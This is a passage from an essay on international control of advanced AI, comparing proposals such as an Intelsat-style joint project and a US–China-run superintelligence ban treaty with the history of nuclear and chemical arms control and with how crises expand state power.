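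A project owned by governments would concentrate more power. The usual precedent is Intelsat, which governments created in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Members voted in proportion to their investment, and the American company Comsat, which also managed the system, started with about 61 per cent of the votes. The first agreement was explicitly interim and committed members to work out permanent terms. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and capped each member at 40 per cent of the board's votes. Comsat later stopped managing the system, and in 2001 the members turned Intelsat into a private company.

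The Americans thus accepted a smaller share of power in a system they had largely built. But they needed partners, since a satellite link between two countries requires a ground station in each. An AGI project might need foreign chips while it was growing but very little from abroad once it succeeded, so its leading member would have less reason to honour a promise to renegotiate. A country could also leave Intelsat and still send its telephone calls through undersea cables. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* draws heavily on Intelsat but adds a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, so a country that left would have no other supplier.

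### Calls for a halt

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project asked for a delay until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Later that month, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026). In September, Wagman's *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) proposed a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

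These proposals would create very different institutions even if they all gave inspectors the same powers. A ban that lasts until scientists agree could be permanent, because they may never agree. A delay to a fixed year would end even if no one had made AI safe. A pact triggered by warning signs would leave developers unrestricted until a sign appeared, and governments would have to agree that one had.

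### A ban run by two governments

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. They want to prevent superintelligence for as long as necessary, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing AI. They estimated that a halt by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint halt with China might gain a couple of years before someone else did, so they want the ban to cover the whole world.

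An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. They could later admit other powerful states. The Council would appoint the head of a technical body that employs the specialists. Both countries would have to agree to every major decision, including amendments. Other countries could recommend changes but not vote on them, so two countries with about a fifth of the world's people would write the rules for everyone.

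The limits on training are measured in FLOP, or single arithmetical operations. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would examine the code and data and allow only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could keep running older, larger models but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ FLOP.

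To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the AI chips are. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Countries would have 120 days to find and register these groups. The owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, but they would have to accept continuous monitoring, such as resident inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use, and perhaps devices that let the Council switch the chips off. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and the Council could limit how many chips companies make each year.

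Scher and colleagues would also require governments to stop research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for training it across scattered computers, and more efficient AI chips. The restrictions would extend to funding, teaching and publishing. Work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars could continue. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The draft says little about penalties except that they must fit the offence and deter others. Its commentary suggests that countries might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

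Countries outside the treaty would face the harshest treatment. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment for making them. If there was credible evidence that anyone was trying to build superintelligence, a member could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage the project, seize its chips or destroy them by military action. Scher and colleagues base this power on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would deny that training a model is an armed attack.

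A member could leave after twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. The ban on building superintelligence would still apply to it after it left, and the remaining members could attack it if it tried to build one.

Some safeguards are specific. A state that attacks another must publish its reasons and say when it will stop, and it may not annex territory or change the government. Members must protect people who report violations and offer them asylum. Inspectors may not carry data out of a training site. But a researcher who loses her job because an official misunderstood her work would have to rely on her own country's courts, since only governments can bring disputes to the Council.

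The safeguards would also bind the two leading countries much less than the rest. Inspectors could demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country, but the Council would have to approve each visit by consensus. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of itself. Either could also block a finding that its own attack on another country was unjustified. For most governments, the treaty would act much like a central authority, while the two strongest would keep a veto similar to the one they have in the UN Security Council.

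### How many people inspectors would watch

Enforcing a ban on large chip clusters would mean monitoring a tiny share of humanity, at least at first. The table compares Scher and colleagues' rough figures for groups with relevant skills to a world population of 8.2 billion.

| People under watch | Number | Share of the world's population |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers at the top AI companies | 5,000 | 1 in 1.6 million |
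| People who attend the main AI conferences | 70,000 | 1 in 117,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million | 1 in 8,200 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | About 10 million | 1 in 820 |
| Everyone, as in Bostrom's panopticon | 8.2 billion | All |

The number of sites is harder to estimate, so the following figures are invented. Suppose the world has AI chips equal to 10 million H100s. Nine million are in data centres of 10,000 each, which makes 900 sites. The other million are in clusters of 100, which makes 10,000 more. Governments would have to find all 10,900. They could then move the small clusters into 100 large facilities, leaving 1,000 places to watch continuously. With ten inspectors at each, the treaty would need 10,000 inspectors. (The IAEA already monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities.)

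Finding chips would be more intrusive than monitoring them afterwards. Intelligence agencies can probably locate a data centre with 10,000 chips from its size and power use, but Scher and colleagues thought finding clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. Police would need sales records, interviews and informers, and they would sometimes search universities and small companies that had done nothing wrong. The restrictions would be severe for the few thousand researchers at the centre of the treaty's controls, because foreign officials could question them and they could no longer publish some of their work.

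### When training gets cheaper

The draft sets the limit at 16 chips so that people can do little with unregistered hardware. Under favourable conditions, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. But if methods kept improving at roughly the rate Carlsmith cited, about threefold a year, work that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 1.2 × 10²² after four years. Sixteen unregistered chips could then finish it in nine days.

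The Council would have to keep lowering the limit to maintain the same level of protection. The limit would fall from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years, and to a fifth of a chip, or roughly one high-end gaming card, after four. Inspectors would then have to look inside people's homes. Scher and colleagues doubted that anyone could monitor consumer computers and thought it morally undesirable to try.

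They propose to restrict research mainly for this reason. If the restrictions slowed efficiency gains to 20 per cent a year, the limit would take about 15 years to fall to one chip. At 10 per cent, it would take 29 years. Control over research can therefore replace some control over hardware, and governments that leave researchers free will have to inspect more computers. Even a very effective research ban could fail if a few people with ordinary computers found a different approach to AI. A single discovery could also lower the limit sharply. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the necessary computation by a factor of about seven, and another advance of that size would lower the limit from 16 chips to about two.

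Inspection might also have to extend from the training of models to their use. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running existing models could not obviously do much to advance superintelligence, so inspectors could largely ignore what people did with them. In 2026, Amodei wanted compulsory tests for AI that automates AI research, and Trager wanted rules for AI that develops its own successors. If models already in use can do this work, a ban on training would not be enough to stop progress, and someone would also have to check what people ask the models to do. Scher and colleagues conceded that controls on use would be more invasive. Hundreds of millions of people use such models, so even automated checks would affect far more people than inspecting data centres would. Some companies already look for users who seek help with biological weapons, but under a treaty, governments could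 decide which questions to forbid.

### The proposals on the five measures

The joint project in the table combines Forethought's monopoly and weighted votes with Intelsat's rules on leaving.

| Measure | Standards body | Open investment | Joint project | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | National safety rules for AI | Companies that develop AGI | All development of AGI | Large training runs, AI chips and some research |
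| Decision | Members adopt standards together | Shareholders, within the host government's rules | Member states, with weighted votes | The United States and China, by consensus |
| Compulsion | Public lists and loss of trade | Company law and the host government | Control of the only AGI | Sanctions, sabotage and military action |
| Exit | Members can leave but may lose trade | Investors can sell their shares | Members can leave but would have no AGI | Twelve months' notice; the state gives up its large chip clusters and the ban still applies |
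| Expiry | Open-ended, if it follows the FATF | None | New terms after a set number of years | Unlimited, with a review every three years |

The ban scores badly on exit and expiry, which matter most to someone who fears tyranny. Scher and colleagues suggested conditions for lifting it, such as years of success in alignment research, but left the details open. Because the Council decides by consensus, either member could keep the restrictions in place after the other thought them unnecessary. If the treaty instead expired after ten years unless both countries renewed it, either could end it by refusing to renew. That would make permanent control less likely but increase the risk of a premature race.

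The joint project has the better expiry clause, but the small group of governments that controlled a superintelligence would have to share it fairly when they renegotiated.

### Use and consent

Institutions can do harm that nobody wrote into their rules. The FATF has acknowledged that some governments misused its standards on terrorist financing to restrict legitimate charities. The FATF also began with a temporary mandate, which its members kept renewing until they made it open-ended in 2019. An AI treaty would give governments more to misuse. A register of researchers and their employers would help a government that wanted to silence scientists, and a broad definition of AI would give it an excuse. Scher and colleagues admitted that their own definition of AI might be too broad, but replied that the danger is greater without a treaty, because between one and ten people might end up controlling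 a superintelligence. That reply is strong if superintelligence is near and developers can control it, but if it is several decades away, the treaty would create new powers long before they were needed.

Readers also cannot tell from a text whether governments would sign it. Chatham House, a British think tank, argued that enforceable agreements were politically impossible for both leading countries because the United States prefers to protect its companies from regulation and China cannot let outsiders examine confidential models and training methods. Scher and colleagues' draft would require such examination for medium-sized training runs. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* describes mutual distrust as an obstacle even to a limited, conditional slowdown. Wagman thought a pact could work without trust, but each side would still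 need enough confidence that the other was also holding back.

Trager's standards body would require less of governments, and he thought they could set it up within months. Scher and colleagues accepted that there was no political will for their treaty and described how countries might approach it in stages. The United States and China would first jointly declare that they would not be the first to use AI cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. They would then report confidentially on their most dangerous systems. Binding limits on training would come only after that, so until then either government could stop without breaking a treaty.

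## The historical record of international control over dangerous technology

Governments came closest to creating a central authority over a dangerous technology in 1946, when the United States offered to put atomic energy under a world agency. The offer failed, and states later set up weaker bodies to limit nuclear and chemical weapons. These cases are relevant to AI treaties because they show which powers governments have agreed to hand over and which they have kept.

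### The American offer

Scientists worried about an arms race before anyone had used an atomic bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to open talks with the Soviet Union about international control. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens.

The destruction of Hiroshima in August 1945 led people to take ideas for international control seriously. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the public and many officials came to expect that any future major war would be atomic and would destroy whole cities. A terrible war had just ended, ordinary politics seemed to have failed, and governments were already founding new international organisations. The physicists who had built the bomb campaigned for international control of it. Domestic pressure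 led President Truman to commit the United States to international control before his Secretary of State had tried to get anything from Moscow in return. Public opinion was inconsistent, though. In September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, while 90 per cent thought other countries would soon build one anyway.

Some thinkers considered international control of atomic energy too modest. Einstein kept calling for a world government in 1947 and 1948, and the State Department dismissed him as naive.

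The detailed plan came from a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote much of its report, which appeared in March 1946. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* rejected both a simple ban on atomic weapons and a ban backed only by inspectors. A uranium mine that supplies power stations looks the same as one that supplies a bomb factory, so inspectors would have to guess the owner's intentions. The committee wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to be the only body allowed to mine uranium or run the dangerous plants. Anyone else who did either would be breaking the rules, whatever their purpose.

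The Authority would own the world's supplies of uranium and thorium, the refineries, the plants that make bomb material and the stockpiles. It would also research atomic explosives so that nobody could surprise it with a new method. Countries and companies could still run small research reactors, produce medical isotopes and, eventually, operate many power stations. They would lease "denatured" fuel from the Authority. The committee thought nobody could easily turn this fuel into a bomb, but denaturing later proved technically impossible.

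The committee also considered how to keep the Authority from becoming too powerful. It wanted to leave as much as possible in national and private hands, and it suggested that a United Nations body supervise the Authority much as committees of Congress supervise American agencies. The main protection was to spread the Authority's plants among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its own soil, its rivals could seize theirs, so it would gain no lead. The committee thought that any United Nations guard would be "little more than a token" and that a country would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough bombs to matter in a war.

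The Authority would therefore have had a monopoly on a technology but almost no force of its own. This is close to the mutual restraint Deudney recommends, and it makes the plan look less tyrannical than its sweeping property rights suggest. The arrangement would be harder to copy for AI, because a government that seized a data centre holding a finished model could start using the model the same day, and other countries would not have a year to respond.

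### Punishment without a veto

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the committee and made the plan tougher. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech of 14 June to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, he said that violators must face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". Offences would include possessing a bomb, separating bomb material and wilfully interfering with the Authority's work. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. National atomic agencies would be subordinate to the Authority as far as its work required, and the Authority's staff would have free access to countries' territory.

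Baruch also shifted mining and refining towards private industry and insisted on a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working.

This proposal went further in compelling states than anything governments have since accepted. The Spectator (1946) observed that it implied an authority "to which every State must surrender sovereign rights". But the speech didn't say who would carry out the punishment. Zaidi and Dafoe think the punishment could have included atomic attack, and in 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. The Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised his country's delegation, expected that any controlling organisation would probably be American in practice. Even without its own army, the authority might have oppressed the Soviet Union if its strongest member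 enforced its decisions.

### Why the plan failed

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The Americans would have had to disarm before they knew whether anyone else was building a bomb.

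The difficulty with both plans was that one side had to go first. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, explained how Baruch's order of steps looked to the Soviet Union. He wrote that it had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the plan asked it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

The negotiators spent much of their energy on the veto, although Acheson and others thought it hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war with it under any voting rule. The same is true of a treaty on AI. Removing the American and Chinese vetoes would bind weaker countries more than the United States or China.

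On 31 December 1946 the Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, the abstentions were in effect a veto, and the plan had failed by early 1947.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan had more than enough reasons to fail. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. Papers from his files, collected in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, indicate that he followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Truman had lost interest by mid-1946. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to catch up, and secrecy rules kept scientists who disagreed from challenging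 him effectively. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Better diplomacy would probably not have brought nuclear weapons under international control. Zaidi and Dafoe think that would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945, or the United States and the Soviet Union being equally strong from the start. The world had fewer than 20 nuclear weapons in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

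In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to bomb the Soviet Union's atomic plants unless it accepted the Baruch Plan. Bertrand Russell, better known as a pacifist, had also wanted the United States to threaten war as part of a scheme for world peace. Truman's government never tried this, because the public was tired of war, Soviet troops would probably have overrun much of Europe, and many officials were confident of keeping the American nuclear lead. A government that expected to lose a decisive lead in AI within months would not have that last reason to wait.

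The episode is mixed evidence on whether catastrophe makes international control more likely. Hiroshima made a radical proposal official policy within a year, but it also convinced Stalin that he needed the weapon.

### The nuclear bargain

Governments later accepted nearly the reverse of Baruch's design. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, countries own their reactors and uranium, and the Agency checks that none of the material goes missing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made such checks compulsory for members without nuclear weapons.

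The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is openly unequal. It allows the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to keep their arsenals and requires them only to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan did not join and built their own. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty is only partly responsible, since American protection also gave countries such as Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb.

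North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. When the agency demanded to see two more sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision after talks with the United States, but left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions, but nobody forced North Korea to rejoin the treaty.

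The International Atomic Energy Agency has gained powers over time, but mostly with each country's consent. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a large weapons programme, and in 1997 the Agency's board approved a stronger, voluntary agreement that gave inspectors access to more sites. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty changed more decisively. It was set to run for 25 years, after which its members would decide how long to extend it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. In agreeing to this, countries without nuclear weapons gave up a regular chance to demand better terms.

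### Inspections that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bars all its members equally from keeping chemical weapons. By July 2023 its inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes of chemicals in all. This is probably the best example of states giving up a whole class of weapon under inspection, although most armies had come to think that chemical weapons were of limited use, and few governments think that of AI.

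Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, and the accused country may not refuse. The Convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote of its members within 12 hours. No member requested one in the Convention's first 25 years. An accuser may have to reveal secret intelligence, faces embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and can expect a demand in return. A 1998 American law also weakens the duty to accept inspections by letting the president refuse them on grounds of national security.

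Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. Member states responded by suspending Syria's voting rights in 2021.

The table compares the two treaties with Baruch's proposal on the five measures.

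| Measure | Baruch's authority | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Atomic energy, from the mine onwards | The spread of nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons and their ingredients |
| Decision | Mostly left open, with no veto over punishment | The IAEA's board judges whether states comply | A council of 41 members, by two-thirds on important matters |
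| Compulsion | Punishment of any state, perhaps by war | A report to the Security Council | Loss of rights; a report to the United Nations |
| Exit | Not mentioned | Three months' notice | 90 days' notice |
| Expiry | Not mentioned | 25 years at first, unlimited since 1995 | Unlimited |

Neither treaty created an authority that could, on its own, oppress anybody. States kept their armies and police, the right to leave the treaty and, in most cases, control over what inspectors saw.

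### Why arms control is rare

Countries often fail to reach even such limited agreements. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat this as a puzzle, because two rivals that agree not to arm can save the money and end up in the same relative position as if both had armed. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain the failures, because a country that wanted to prove its honesty could let inspectors go wherever they liked.

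Inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see how to win a war. In Coe and Vaynman's model, one country might arm in secret while another watches it and can respond by attacking or by arming too. A deal can work only if inspections are likely enough to catch violations that cheating isn't worthwhile, but don't reveal so much that the watching country would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping its word. If the openness needed to deter cheating would also make exploitation worthwhile, no deal can work, even though both countries would be better off with one.

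To use invented numbers, suppose a deal requires a 70 per cent chance of catching a violation each year. For battleships, spies alone might give an 80 per cent chance, so the countries can make a deal without inspectors. For a certain type of missile, spies give a 40 per cent chance, but inspectors can raise this to 70 without learning much else, so a deal is still possible. For a weapon made in secret laboratories, spies give a 20 per cent chance, and the inspected country cannot safely let inspectors raise it above 50, so no deal is possible.

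If inspections had no military cost, the model would always allow a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman tested the idea on three periods. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use what they revealed to overthrow Saddam Hussein. American analysts knew that Iraq was good at hiding things, so finding nothing did not reassure them. This led to a war in 2003 over weapons that did not exist. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces for fear of exposing their weakness, while France insisted on inspections to be sure that Germany remained weaker. The great powers did limit the construction of battleships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside. They accepted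 inspectors only rarely, as in the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, when they thought inspections would reveal little.

These contests account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that does not mean the problem of inspection caused 40 per cent of all arming. Coe and Vaynman found the problem in every period they examined, but they chose the periods themselves, and other scholars blame domestic politics for many of the failed negotiations. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks can block agreements mainly because adequate inspection really is dangerous. The cases are better evidence for their explanation of how negotiations fail than for any estimate of how often this happens.

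The theory predicts more trouble when a weapon is small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, and Coe and Vaynman give cyber weapons as an example. Producing bomb-grade uranium takes large plants that inspectors can watch from a few places, but a country can turn the uranium into a weapon at almost any military base. Training a very large AI model resembles producing the uranium, and using a finished model resembles making the weapon, which is a reason to expect limits on training before limits on use. But inspectors who examined training code, as Scher and colleagues propose, would see some of a country's most valuable secrets.

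### How much authority states give away

Arms control is a small part of what international organisations do, so the record of other organisations matters too. *A Theory of International Organization*, by Liesbet Hooghe, Tobias Lenz and Gary Marks (2019), scores 76 organisations between 1950 and 2010 on two ways that states hand over authority. Delegation is how much independent officials and courts may do, and pooling is how far members have given up their vetoes and accepted collective decisions. The two scores often differ. Organisations with a broad remit tend to delegate more, while large ones with a narrow task are readier to vote by majority. If a large AI body with a narrow task followed this pattern, its members could outvote one another but would give its staff little independence.

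In *The International Authority Database*, Michael Zürn, Alexandros Tokhi and Martin Binder (2021) covered 34 organisations from 1920 to 2013. They divided governing into seven functions, including making rules, monitoring and enforcement, and recorded for each how independent the organisation was and how far its decisions bound members. They found that international authority had grown considerably since the Second World War. Because the database relies mainly on formal rules, it can show that states have accepted more majority voting and more independent officials, but not whether powerful members obey decisions they dislike or how those decisions affect ordinary people.

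International organisations are also less permanent than they look. In *Death of international organizations*, Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020) counted 561 intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815 and found that about 39 per cent had ceased to exist. This is some comfort to anyone who fears lock-in, but she later found that organisations were most likely to die in a war or an economic crisis if they were young, had few members or lacked a central structure. A worldwide AI authority with a strong central staff would therefore be more likely to survive such shocks.

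### Organisations that help oppressive governments

An international body can contribute to oppression without ruling anyone itself. Maria Debre (2021) found in *The dark side of regionalism* that membership in regional organisations made up largely of other autocracies helps autocratic governments last longer. Fellow members can provide money, diplomatic support and sometimes troops. In March 2011, for example, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent forces to Bahrain in the name of the Gulf Cooperation Council while Bahrain's monarchy was suppressing mass protests.

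Even organisations that promote democracy may do some harm. In *The Unintended Consequences of Democracy Promotion*, Anna Meyerrose (2020) studied new democracies since the end of the Cold War and found that membership in such organisations was associated with a greater risk of democratic decline and with weaker checks on the executive. She argues that international organisations deal mostly with presidents and ministers, which strengthens them relative to parliaments, and that they also take over policy questions that parties used to fight about.

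Neither result proves that the organisations caused the outcome. Autocrats who expect to stay in power may be the ones who join organisations with other autocrats, and new democracies with weak parties may seek outside help. Still, Meyerrose's explanation could apply to AI. If governments negotiate and run an AI treaty through a few senior officials, parliaments may be unable to change its rules.

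### The missing precedent

No worldwide organisation has become a tyranny. The nearest regional case is probably the Warsaw Pact, a military alliance that on paper respected its members' independence. In November 1956 Hungary's government announced that it was leaving, and within days Soviet tanks crushed the uprising that had brought it to power. The power belonged to the Soviet army, and the alliance's institutions were weak. Even so, a member cannot leave an alliance if the leading country has overwhelming force and wants it to stay.

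The United Nations has occasionally governed people directly. From 1999 its chief official in Kosovo held all legislative and executive power there, and residents could not vote him out. The UN mission he led organised elections and passed most of its powers to local institutions, which is evidence that an unelected international government can give up control. But the Security Council had set up the mission for an initial 12 months, to continue until the Council decided otherwise, so any permanent member could veto ending it. The mission still existed 25 years later.

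Nuclear weapons are also an easier case for international control than AI. The IAEA uses a threshold of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly what a country might need for a first bomb, and its inspectors can weigh and seal the material. Inspectors cannot do that with a copied AI model, although they can count the chips that run it. Zaidi and Dafoe add that private companies lead AI development, that AI is already valuable throughout the economy, and that a country may never have as much of it as it needs. With nuclear weapons, a country gains little more once it is sure it can strike back after an attack. On the other hand, today's great powers know more about one another than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and their interests are less opposed.

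The clean record's value as evidence depends on which organisations count as comparable. If each of the 76 bodies in Hooghe and her colleagues' data had run a 4 per cent risk of becoming oppressive, the chance that none would become oppressive would have been only about 4.5 per cent. The true risk for bodies like these is therefore probably lower. But nearly all of them lack police and soldiers, so they could hardly have oppressed anyone. If only two had enough power to be a fair test, and each had run a 50 per cent risk, there would still have been a one in four chance that neither became oppressive.

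The sample is also biased, because governments chose which powers to grant. They rejected the authority Baruch proposed, kept the right to withdraw from the two treaties that followed, and left sanctions and force to the Security Council, where the five permanent members can still veto them. They have also left the most intrusive inspections unused. An AI authority that had its own means of enforcement and that members could not leave would have powers governments have refused to give any worldwide body.

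## What emergencies and disasters have done to political power

Governments might grant such powers if they were frightened enough. The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the surveillance and data company Palantir, thinks fear of catastrophe could bring a tyrannical world state to power. But a catastrophe might also lead governments to repair existing institutions, or it might set governments against one another or destroy them. Researchers have studied how wars, storms, epidemics and states of emergency affected political power, mostly within single countries.

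### Fear of Armageddon

Thiel uses the name "Antichrist" for a person or system that aims to rule everyone. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who gains power shortly before the end of the world. In an October 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, Thiel said that if such a figure came to power, "it would be by talking about Armageddon all the time". He gave four private lectures on the subject in 2025. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, he called the modern Antichrist "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and counted Bostrom, the climate activist Greta Thunberg and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky among its "legionnaires".

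Thiel returned to the subject in a July 2026 essay with Sam Wolfe for the religious magazine *First Things*. In the extracts in Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026), he likened the Antichrist's promise of peace and security to the theologian Hans Küng's plan for world peace through agreement among religions. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the essay's villain as a well-meaning administrator who cites AI, nuclear war and climate change to justify regulating the whole world.

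Thiel's political argument does not depend on his theology. He told the Hoover Institution that two novelists of the early 1900s had imagined a charismatic man taking over the world but could not explain why people would submit to him. Thiel thought nuclear weapons provided the reason. People would normally reject a worldwide surveillance state, but they might accept one if they believed the alternative was extinction. To stop anyone from building dangerous AI, such a state might have to monitor every keystroke, and Thiel thought it would be "like East Germany with no escape". Caplan and Somin had already warned of a world government that nobody could check or leave, and Thiel adds an account of how one might start.

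Lichtenberg replied that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. Palantir depends on light oversight of surveillance technology, and the AI companies in his circle benefit from permissive rules. The New Republic's *What's Up With Peter Thiel's Obsession With the Antichrist?* pointed out that Palantir helps the American government with surveillance. Thiel's financial interest is a good reason to examine his argument closely, but it doesn't refute the argument. Caplan made much the same one in 2008, when there was hardly any AI regulation to oppose. Lichtenberg also objected that the religious framing ends discussion. If regulators are seen as helping the Antichrist, nobody can ask whether a particular rule is well designed, and an organisation that certifies countries' safety laws looks as bad as a treaty that lets its members bomb data centres. Thiel was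 less absolute at the Hoover Institution, where he accepted that countries need some treaties and wanted sceptics to negotiate them.

His account of how a world state might start has already failed one test. Hiroshima frightened people as much as any event could, and campaigners argued that the choice was "one world or none", but governments did not create a world authority.

### Harm from the response

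Fear of a disaster can also do harm without producing a world state. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) use "response risk", a term from climate research, for the danger that measures against a feared disaster do more harm than good. Their examples are mostly American. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, giving the government wide powers of detention and surveillance. During the Cold War, the threat of a sudden nuclear attack led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear launch, and to build a system of military secrecy that weakened democratic control. Cremer and Kemp call this habit of tightening control in a crisis the "Stomp Reflex".

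They disagree with Thiel, who expects a terrified public to accept tyranny. They cite research on disasters which found that ordinary people rarely panic but those in charge often do. This is why they want citizens' assemblies to approve policies against catastrophic risks. Such an assembly might help if it had months to deliberate, but elected politicians did little to restrain the government in the first weeks after the September 2001 attacks, when the Senate passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to one.

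Cremer and Kemp chose examples of responses that went wrong, so we can't tell from them how often responses go wrong. The harm in these examples also needs to be weighed against the disasters that governments were trying to prevent. A harmful surveillance law could still be worth having if it stopped an attack that would have killed millions, although Cremer and Kemp found little or no evidence that mass surveillance had prevented terrorist attacks in the United States.

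### Reform and collapse

Some disasters have led to modest reform. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and within five months IAEA members had adopted one convention on reporting nuclear accidents and another on helping countries that suffer them. Neither convention gave the IAEA control over any country's reactors.

A much worse disaster might leave nobody able to reform anything. In *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* (2023), Haydn Belfield considered whether societies could recover from a global collapse. Recovering societies would probably start with local governments, because a world authority needs long-distance communication, transport and taxes. Several kingdoms replaced the western Roman Empire, while the eastern half survived for almost another thousand years. Uneven damage could also intensify rivalry, since a country that escaped the worst might suddenly be much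 stronger than its neighbours.

### What national governments kept

Robert Higgs, an economic historian, gave the best-known account of the ratchet in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that the American government took new powers in both world wars and the Great Depression, gave some of them back when each crisis ended, and kept the rest. Officials and the people who benefited from the new programmes defended them, and the public got used to a larger government.

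Spending alone does not show this very clearly, because federal spending rose from about 10 per cent of national output in 1940 to more than 40 per cent in 1944, then fell to about 11 per cent in 1948. But Higgs cared more about what a government may do than about its budget. In 1933 President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country under a 1917 law for dealing with wartime enemies. The Second World War also expanded the income tax from about 4 million people to more than 40 million, and it remained a mass tax in peacetime.

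Higgs's evidence comes from one country and only a few crises. In one of them, the depression of the 1890s, leaders who believed in limited government expanded it very little. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the largest governments in the world, so governments must also grow for other reasons. The growth that the ratchet describes also isn't necessarily oppressive, since it can take the form of an income tax that pays for schools rather than a secret police force.

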